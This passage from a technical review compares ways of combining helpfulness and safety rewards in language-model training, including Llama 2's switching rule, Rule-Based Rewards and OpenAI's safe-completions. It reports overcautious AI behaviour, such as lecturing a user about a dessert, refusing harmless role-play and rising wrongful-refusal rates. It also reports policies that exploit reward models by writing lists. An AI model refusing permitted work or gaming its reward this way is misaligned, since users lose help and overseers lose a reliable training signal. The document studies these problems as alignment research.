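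The theory doesn't predict such large differences. Wachi and colleagues showed that plain sequential training already gives the first reward its full weight, and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 only raises that weight from 1 to 1.1. However, the theorem assumes that each round finds the exact best policy over all possible responses. In practice, the second round trains only on its own preference pairs, which don't show whether the model still behaves on other text as the first round trained it to.

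In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model forgets under plain sequential DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in turn, in both orders, with data from four sources. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which the policy favours the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

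| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Accuracy on the first, after round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
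| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Forgetting was common but partial, and it depended on the objectives and their order. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a model trained for harmlessness stayed harmless after training on helpfulness, but training on harmlessness second removed most of the earlier gain in helpfulness. On UltraFeedback, where the two objectives reward similar answers, training on the second objective also improved the first. A developer who trains in sequence therefore has to measure the earlier objective again after each round, and can't assume that a result from one dataset applies to another.

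Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second round's gradients opposed the first objective's, as in the conflicts that RACO addresses. The gradients were almost exactly perpendicular in every case, even where the model forgot. This suggests that a method that only corrects opposing gradients would have prevented little of this forgetting. Bhandari and colleagues regard the evidence as suggestive because they measured only the small set of added parameters that they trained. The result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, who trained on pairs that the two objectives often labelled in opposite ways. In Bhandari and colleagues' HH-RLHF data, fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both sets and no pair had opposite labels.

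## Two reward models and a switching rule in Llama 2-Chat

In 2023 Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of its openly released Llama 2 models, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Reinforcement learning used only one of the two scores for each response, whereas MODPO counts every objective for every response. Meta's rule is a clear example of combining rewards without adding them up. The problem it addressed had already appeared in an assistant that Anthropic trained a year earlier.

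### Anthropic's single preference model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

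Bai and colleagues mixed the separate datasets and trained one reward model on them, using the Bradley-Terry approach. The model produced a single score, which they used directly as the reward.

Bai and colleagues found that the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflicted. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture largely fixed this, especially in larger models. When they raised the weight on the harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that the reward model in effect learns to classify the request first and then score the response based on that classification, and that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones.

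Early versions of the trained assistants had a related problem. They gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Flat refusals received high harmlessness scores, and the data contained little about good responses to harmful requests because the crowdworkers had been picking out the worse response. With a single score there were no weights to adjust, so Bai and colleagues used more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which partly solved the problem.

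### Why Meta trained two reward models

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say they trained two reward models because of this tension. They argue that a single model would have to learn both which response is better and which prompts are adversarial, and that using two models makes each one's task easier. Meta's annotators compared responses under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and produced over 1.4 million comparisons in total.

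The helpfulness model also trained on safety comparisons and public datasets, and about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. That 10% especially helped the safety model compare pairs in which both responses were safe.

The table shows how often each model picked the annotator's choice on test data of each kind.

| Test data | Pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|
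| Safety | All | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety | One response "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness | All | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness | One response "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Each reward model was most accurate on its own kind of data. The helpfulness model was nearly as accurate as the safety model on safety data, but the safety model was not much better than chance on helpfulness data. The low averages mostly reflect pairs of responses that were hard to tell apart. The safety model was right 94% of the time when one response was safe and the other unsafe, and 57% of the time when both were safe.

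These figures support the claim that the two tasks differ, but they don't show that two models work better than one. To show that, Meta would have needed to compare them with a single model trained on a balanced mixture of data. The published comparison includes only the two specialised models and some from outside Meta.

Llama 2's reward-model loss contains a "margin", which has nothing to do with MODPO's margin reward. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response, and Touvron and colleagues subtracted a number $m$ that depended on this rating:

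$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

In one version, the target margin $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure, so a stronger preference required a wider gap in scores. The margin depended on the strength of the annotator's preference, not on a secondary objective. It raised overall accuracy on helpfulness slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%, and accuracy on pairs labelled "significantly better" from 79.1% to 80.7%. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, which Touvron and colleagues flag as a possible problem for reinforcement learning.

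### The rule

Touvron and colleagues give the rule as part of the reward for PPO, which they used only in the last stage of training. Earlier versions of the model learned from the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. Write $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The combined score is

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

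Meta had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might elicit unsafe responses. The threshold of 0.15 is meant to catch unsafe responses to the other prompts. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught about 90%, presumably with more false alarms.

The combined score then goes through two more steps before the KL penalty comes off:

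$$\tilde R_c = \text{whiten}\big(\text{logit}(R_c)\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A reward model's raw output can be any number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The logit reverses this, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.15 becomes about −1.7. Whitening normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues say whitening made training more stable and balanced the reward with the KL penalty.

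Whitening happens after the switch, so it puts the pooled scores on a standard scale but does not align the two models' scores with each other. If helpfulness scores are generally higher than safety scores before whitening, they remain higher afterwards.

A fixed threshold also requires scores that mean the same thing for every prompt. Bradley-Terry training does not ensure this, because it leaves an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Meta therefore added a term to the safety model's loss that trains it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. With this term, the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 rose from 73% to 90%.

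### Two prompts worked through

Touvron and colleagues publish scores for some individual responses, so the rule can be applied to them. In one example, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up, and the response explains. It scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt has no safety tag, 0.21 clears the threshold and the response receives its helpfulness score, which is 3.9 after the logit. If the prompt has a tag, the same response receives its safety score, which is −1.3 after the logit.

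The second prompt asks for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The five responses come from models trained with increasing amounts of safety data. The last three columns show rewards after the logit but before whitening, which would not change their order. The weighted sum gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.2.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Rule, tagged | Rule, untagged | Weighted sum |
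|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting jokes | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 | −0.09 |
| A joke about age, with a reminder to be kind | 0.18 | 0.66 | −1.52 | **0.66** | 0.23 |
| Declines offensive jokes, offers milder ones | 0.91 | 0.48 | 2.31 | −0.08 | **0.40** |
| Declines, suggests wordplay and self-mockery | 0.94 | 0.41 | **2.75** | −0.36 | 0.26 |
| Declines, gives similar advice | 0.93 | 0.38 | 2.59 | −0.49 | 0.13 |

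The rule gives the highest score to a response with no jokes if the prompt is tagged, and to one that only just clears the safety threshold if it isn't. The compromise in the third row doesn't score highest in either case, because the rule never combines the two scores of an acceptable response. The weighted sum does give the compromise the highest score, and would do so at any helpfulness weight between about 0.61 and 0.84.

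On tagged prompts, the switching rule prevents a high helpfulness score from making up for a safety failing, which could happen under a weighted sum. On untagged prompts, the rule protects helpfulness, because a response that has cleared the safety threshold gains nothing from extra caution.

The rule behaves worst at the switch. In another of Meta's examples, a user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, and the model lectures the user about sexual activity with inanimate objects. This response scores 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.07 if the prompt is untagged. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 would receive a reward of 0.14, which is higher than the reward for the harmless lecture. The AI newsletter Interconnects also criticised how the method handles cases where one score is high and the other low.

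### What more safety data did to helpfulness

Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning and one without. The version trained with them had higher safety scores and about the same helpfulness scores, though these scores came from the same reward models that guided training.

In a second experiment, Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the number of safety examples in six steps, from none to about 100,000. The average safety score rose sharply, and the average helpfulness score stayed level. They describe this as an experiment on the reinforcement learning stage, but they refer to the training recipe for supervised fine-tuning. The results are therefore better evidence about the data than about the switching rule.

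Although average helpfulness stayed level, adding safety data made the model less helpful on a few prompts. Wrongful refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts, or from one case to eight. They rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. In another prompt, the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. With half the safety data, the model played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness, but with all of it, the model declined to discuss pizza in a professional setting and scored 0.04.

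### One preference model per principle

Llama 2 had two reward models, and the same idea extends to more. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF), Williams (2024) split human preferences into 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged pairs of responses on each principle, and Williams trained a separate preference model on each set of judgements. The baseline was a single preference model trained as in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), where an AI judge applies broad principles that each cover much of what people want.

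Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores:

- a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human preference data
- the lowest score
- a softened version of the lowest score
- a low quantile, at one third
- the median
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores
- the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them

Williams measured how often six of the combining functions, all but the disagreement penalty, picked the response that people had preferred in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. All six beat the single preference model, and the differences among the six were indistinguishable from noise. The same was true when Williams trained GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, against the combined scores and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results.

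The gain from splitting was much larger than any gain from the choice of function. Combined preference models built on GPT-2-medium were slightly more accurate than a single one built on Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. Across 4,238 judgements, crowdworkers preferred by a large margin a Llama-2-7B assistant trained with MORLAIF to one trained on a single score. When the 12 preference models were built on GPT-2-medium instead, the assistant did about as well as the one trained on a single score. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Williams warns that it may be smaller still for frontier models.

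The combining function can still matter, most of all when objectives conflict, as in the roast example. Both of Williams's tests measure agreement with an overall preference, and some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, so most reasonable functions will usually pick the same response. None of the seven functions resembles Llama 2's rule, because they depend only on the scores and not on the kind of prompt.

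Separate scores also make problems in the data easier to see. When Williams fitted the weights, the model that scored responses for avoiding sycophancy received a negative weight, because people tended to prefer the more sycophantic response. A developer can set that weight to zero without collecting new data. Doing so slightly lowered the measured accuracy, but a response was counted as correct if people preferred it, even if they preferred it for being sycophantic.

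### One model with several outputs

Running 12 full reward models would take a lot of compute. Williams avoided most of this by training a small set of added parameters for each principle on top of a shared model, and found that in GPT-2 these worked as well as full models. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* instead used a single network, the small language model RoBERTa, with separate outputs for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and added the four outputs with equal weights. Training a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on this reward raised its safety score from 0.42 to 0.70 and its other three scores by 0.04 to 0.13. The same reward model was used for training and evaluation, so these gains are weak evidence that the policy improved.

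A reward model with several outputs is usually trained on ratings of individual qualities, which are scarcer than comparisons between responses. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training one network on both kinds of data. One output gives an overall score and is trained on chosen and rejected responses. The others predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and are trained to minimise the squared error. The total loss is the sum of the comparison loss and the rating loss, and a single pass through the network produces every score.

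They tested the result on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a reward model scores the better response higher. The table shows results with 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses.

| Output tested | Base model | Benchmark | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Attribute scores | Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 55.8 | 65.4 |
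| Attribute scores | Mistral 7B | RewardBench | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Attribute scores | Mistral 7B | RM-Bench | 52.0 | 64.4 |

The gains are large, but the joint model was trained on both datasets and each comparison model on only one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra data rather than the shared network.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training the two models separately and combining their scores. This takes two passes, and the weaker attribute model made the results worse. When used to pick the best of many sampled responses, the separate pair did worse than the overall-preference model alone. The jointly trained model did better than both, as judged by a larger reward model used in place of human judges. Its overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so a developer could train with the attribute ratings and ignore the attribute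 scores afterwards.

Their theoretical explanation is a proof that a high overall score guarantees a certain minimum average attribute score, provided that the two are positively correlated. This assumption is plausible for qualities like correctness and coherence, which good responses tend to share. It is much less plausible for helpfulness and safety on adversarial prompts, where Bai and colleagues found that learning one objective alone made a model worse than chance at the other. A shared network may still handle that conflict if it is large enough and trained on both kinds of data, as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was. But the developer should keep separate outputs for the conflicting objectives, because an average would hide the fact that a very helpful response is unsafe.

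## Added and multiplied safety rewards at OpenAI

Llama 2's rule uses one of two scores for each response, while OpenAI has published two designs that use both. The first adds a safety score to a helpfulness score, and the second multiplies them. According to OpenAI's blog post *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company developed the first for GPT-4 and the second for GPT-5.

### Rule-Based Rewards

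In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues point out that when instructions for labelling safety data leave gaps, annotators fill them with their own judgement. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US. Fixing such a fault or changing the safety policy often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

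Their alternative is to write the policy as rules that a language model can check. The policy sorts requests into three types by how the model should respond. The model should comply with some requests and give others a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. Requests about self-harm may need a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's emotional state but still declines to describe methods. For each type, Mu and colleagues list *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, or answers at least part of the request.

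A grader model reads the prompt and the response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1, called a feature. Further features combine several propositions into the probability that the response is, for example, ideal or disallowed. Each type of request has between 18 and 23 features. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

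where $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the $\phi_i$ are the features and the $w_i$ are their weights.

The method needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest 44%, on 518 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand and also used to tune the grader's instructions.

### Fitting the weights

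The weights have to make the total reward, not just the part from the rules, rank responses correctly. The helpful-only model may score a detailed answer to a dangerous request higher than a refusal, so the rules have to outweigh that difference.

Mu and colleagues took about 6,700 safety-related prompts and had a model write four responses to each, with known faults. For a request that deserves a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer containing the disallowed content. The rules determine the ranking, so nobody has to label these responses. The weights then minimise a *hinge loss*, averaged over pairs in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$:

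$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)\big]$$

A pair of responses stops contributing to the loss once the better response leads by one point. Suppose the helpful-only reward model gives 3 points to a dangerous answer and 1 point to a refusal. Without the rules, the loss is 3. It reaches zero when the rules add 3 more points to the refusal than to the dangerous answer. Two of those points close the gap between the original scores, and the third gives the refusal its one-point lead. With a different reward model, the same rules would need different weights.

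Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few of them. About 300 prompts per type of request were enough.

This procedure protects helpfulness by keeping the safety reward small. The hinge loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one, and Mu and colleagues penalized large weights as strongly as they could without causing more ranking errors. When they set the weights by hand, the model generally refused more acceptable requests. One hand-set version, with weights ten times those of another, was about as safe as a model trained on human safety data and wrongly refused far less often than that model. The fitted weights are therefore one reasonable compromise among several.

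Safety is less protected because every feature lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much the rules can change the total, while the helpful-only score has no fixed upper limit. If reinforcement learning finds an unsafe response that scores much higher for helpfulness than the examples used in fitting, the penalty may be too small to offset that score.

### Results against human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three models, each about the size of GPT-4. The first was trained only on helpfulness data. The second was also trained on human comparisons for the safety prompts, made by annotators who had worked with similar policies for months. The third used Rule-Based Rewards. Researchers judged the models' responses to 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a refusal, without seeing which model wrote each response. An automated evaluation used a larger set of prompts.

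The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two percentages to its left, so it is low if either is low.

| Evaluation | Training | No disallowed content | No wrongful refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human | Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Human | Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |
| Automated | Helpful-only | 87.0% | 97.8% | 92.1 |
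| Automated | Human feedback | 99.0% | 84.4% | 91.1 |
| Automated | Rule-Based Rewards | 94.0% | 95.0% | 94.4 |

The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards had the best F1 score because it wrongly refused 3% of acceptable requests, compared with 15% for the model trained on human safety data. But F1 weights wrongful refusals and unsafe answers equally, and even the helpful-only model scored higher on it than the model trained on human safety data.

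The human-feedback model was clearly safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it produced disallowed content 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the rule-based model. These rates were measured with the same propositions that supplied the training reward. The gap was smaller when measured with two other classifiers, at about 1% for the human-feedback model and 4% to 5% for the rule-based model.

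The human-feedback baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Its first version refused every acceptable request in the evaluation because too few of the comparisons ranked a proper answer above a refusal. Mu and colleagues added more examples of bad refusals and retrained it, but it still refused too often. The human safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, so a small imbalance had a large effect. Rule-Based Rewards avoid this problem by penalising the policy directly for each wrongful refusal. In tests on smaller models, adding the rules to the overcautious human-feedback reward model cut wrongful refusals by 16%.

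The extra reward did little harm to general ability. All three models scored similarly on four capability tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

### Safe-completions

Rule-Based Rewards depend on deciding in advance what kind of response a request should get, which an automatic classifier did during training. The classifier agreed with human labels on 85% of the requests it marked for an answer and 90% of those it marked for a hard refusal.

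*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that for many requests, neither complying nor refusing is right. The paper calls a request *dual-use* if it could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In one example, a user wants electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained either to comply or to refuse, answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

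Safe-completion training judges the response instead. It uses two scores, both between 0 and 1:

- **Safety**, $s$, measures how well the response follows the content policy. A fully compliant response scores 1, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and borderline, less serious violations fall in between.
- **Helpfulness**, $h$, is high if the response helps in either of two ways. Direct help does what the user asked. Indirect help serves the user's wider goals and well-being, for instance by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

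The reward is their product, $r = h \cdot s$. The scores depend on the prompt and the final response, not on the model's reasoning.

Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. To create the examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then records its reasoning and answer. A judge model removes unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. The examples show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that redirects the user. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the multiplied reward.

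OpenAI also changed the test in its illicit-behaviour policy from whether the user wants advice on wrongdoing to whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of common car-theft methods, for example, is now acceptable. But if a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

### Comparison with refusal training

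Yuan and colleagues trained one model with refusal training and another with safe-completion training, keeping everything else the same. Both used a setup like that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those two differ in many other ways.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses per prompt. A reasoning model graded each response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by the user's apparent intent.

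| User's intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe responses, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1.0 | 10 points higher |

Safe-completion training improved safety most on dual-use prompts, as intended. In the controlled comparison, it made the model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

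The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts could come partly from more constructive refusals, which the reward for indirect help trains the model to give. The grading scale gives 1 to a flat refusal, 2 to a response that offers safety education and 3 to one with useful alternatives.

A separate grader, which did not see the content policy, rated how harmful the unsafe responses were. In both pairs, and for all three kinds of intent, safe-completion training shifted these ratings from moderate or high towards low or negligible. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. In the production pair, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to these prompts were rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

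Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer responses that they considered clearly unsafe.

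These results support the method as a whole, but they can't show how much of the gain comes from multiplying the scores. The two controlled models learned from different example answers as well as different rewards, and Yuan and colleagues don't report a model trained on the sum of the same two scores.

### A sum and a product on the same responses

To compare multiplying the rewards with adding them, suppose a user makes a dual-use request and the policy could respond in four ways. The weighted sum gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.2.

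| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, unsafe | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Partial answer, safe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Full answer, mild violation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The unsafe answer scores higher than the safe partial one under the sum, 0.72 to 0.60, but lower under the product, 0 to 0.50. A developer could correct the sum's ranking by lowering the helpfulness weight below 0.71, or below 0.56 if a bare refusal were the only safe option. But lowering the weight also weakens the reward for helpfulness on every harmless request. With the product, helpfulness counts in full whenever a response is completely safe.

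However, the product cancels the reward for helpfulness entirely only when the safety score is zero. In the last row, a full answer with a mild violation scores higher than the safe partial answer, and would with any safety score above 0.56. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but this reward still lets helpfulness outweigh a small violation. A firm limit would need something like a threshold or a constraint.

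Multiplication also requires scores with a meaningful zero, which ordinary preference scores lack. A weighted sum depends on the scale of the scores but not on a constant offset, while the reverse is true of a product. With raw scores, two negative numbers would multiply to a positive reward. OpenAI avoids this by making zero mean a definite violation of a written policy.

The main drawback of multiplying the rewards is that an error in the safety score can erase the helpfulness signal. If the safety model wrongly gives a harmless full answer a score of 0, the product falls from 0.90 to 0, below the reward for a bare refusal. Under the weighted sum, the same error lowers the answer's score from 0.92 to 0.72, which is still higher than the scores for the refusal and the partial answer.

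Training can tolerate occasional random errors by the safety model. If the safety model never misjudges the partial answer, the full answer has the higher average product unless the model wrongly rejects it more than 44% of the time. Systematic errors do more damage. If a safety model rejected nearly every detailed answer about drug doses, for example, the policy could not learn which of those answers are good. It would learn to redirect the user instead, because a polite refusal with alternatives earns a reasonable score for indirect help.

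There is also a weakness when helpfulness is low. Going from unsafe to safe adds 0.9 to the reward for a very helpful response but only 0.1 for a nearly useless one, so there is little incentive to make an offensive, unhelpful response harmless.

### Adding log-sigmoid scores

The transformed sum that Wang and colleagues proposed is closely related to a product. Their goal is a policy that writes as the reference model does, but only gives responses that are good on every objective, where "good" means preferable to the chosen reference response. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

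$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good on every objective} \mid x,y)$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the best policy for a reward equal to the logarithm of that probability. For independent judgements the probability is a product, so its logarithm is the transformed sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response's score on objective $i$.

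The logarithm makes a large difference when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Suppose an unsafe answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 1% chance on safety, while a safe partial answer has chances of 50% and 99%. The products are 0.009 and 0.495. With $\beta = 1$, using these products directly as rewards raises the odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one by a factor of 1.6, while using their logarithms raises the odds by a factor of 55. Lowering $\beta$ would strengthen both effects. But a low safety probability can reduce the plain product by at most the helpfulness score, while the penalty from the logarithm has no limit. A confident false alarm from the safety model would therefore do more harm with the logarithm.

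The transformation limits how much a response can gain once its score is already high. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes a response ten times as likely under the raw score but only about 1% more likely under the transformed one. A policy therefore gains less from exploiting a reward model's errors. Wang and colleagues found that policies trained on raw scores increasingly wrote lists when rewarded for helpfulness, and told users to see a therapist or another professional when rewarded for harmlessness. The transformation reduced both tendencies. Both of its parts are necessary. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse.

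Wang and colleagues also compared the two sums without reinforcement learning, by sampling up to 191 responses and keeping the one with the best combined score. The transformed sum again did better. Since these responses stay close to what the original model would write, they attribute this gain mainly to the requirement that a response do well on both objectives.

The reference values replace weights as the way to balance the objectives. If the reference for helpfulness is low, responses soon count as helpful enough and training concentrates on harmlessness. For reinforcement learning on both objectives, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the original model's scores, lower than the 85th percentile they used for helpfulness alone.

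### Separate tasks for beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave the secondary aim its own share of the training tasks, whereas all the methods described so far give each response two scores. They defined 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations that test these traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation comes with criteria for a good response.

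These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard tasks made up the rest. OpenAI also trained a baseline model on the standard tasks alone, with the same amount of compute. Mixing the data this way resembles a weighted sum with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, except that the sum runs over tasks. No single response involves a tradeoff between a trait and the standard reward, so the two don't need a common scale within a response. The two kinds of task can still pull the model's parameters in different directions.

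On held-out conversations about the traits, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 independently built evaluations on topics such as deception, reward hacking and medical advice. The model beat the baseline on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

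Two further experiments help explain the gains. In one, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait reward had improved results on seven, so the reward mattered more than the conversations. In the other, they used only conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

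Performance on the main training objectives did not fall in the tests. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 71.5% to 76.2%, and the score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. Gains in competition mathematics and instruction following were too small to distinguish from noise.

The drawback was that the model refused more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where refusing may often be appropriate because many of the prompts ask for something harmful, and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, since the model also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

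Jagadeesh and colleagues also report that the model was harder to steer towards bad behaviour. A prompt telling it to act as a poor medical adviser lowered its average score on five health evaluations by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. It also degraded less after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not come from the traits.

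All this evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, and many of the evaluations are internal. The published error bars cover variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs. The study also did not combine scores for both aims on the same response, so it does not show whether separate tasks work better than adding or multiplying rewards.

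## A limit on harm in Safe RLHF

Enough extra helpfulness can make up for a mild safety violation under OpenAI's multiplied reward, as it can under a weighted sum. In constrained training, the developer instead sets a limit on one measure, such as average harm, and training maximises another, such as helpfulness, within that limit. The developer then has to decide how much harm is acceptable, rather than how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

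The usual algorithm still trains on a weighted sum at every step, but it raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it once the policy meets the limit. In theory, with a KL penalty, each achievable limit has a fixed weight that would give the same policy, but nobody knows that weight in advance.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models from an older branch of reinforcement learning that deals with safety constraints. Its 7-billion-parameter models are long out of date, but researchers in 2026 still use the method as a baseline.

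### Labels for help and harm

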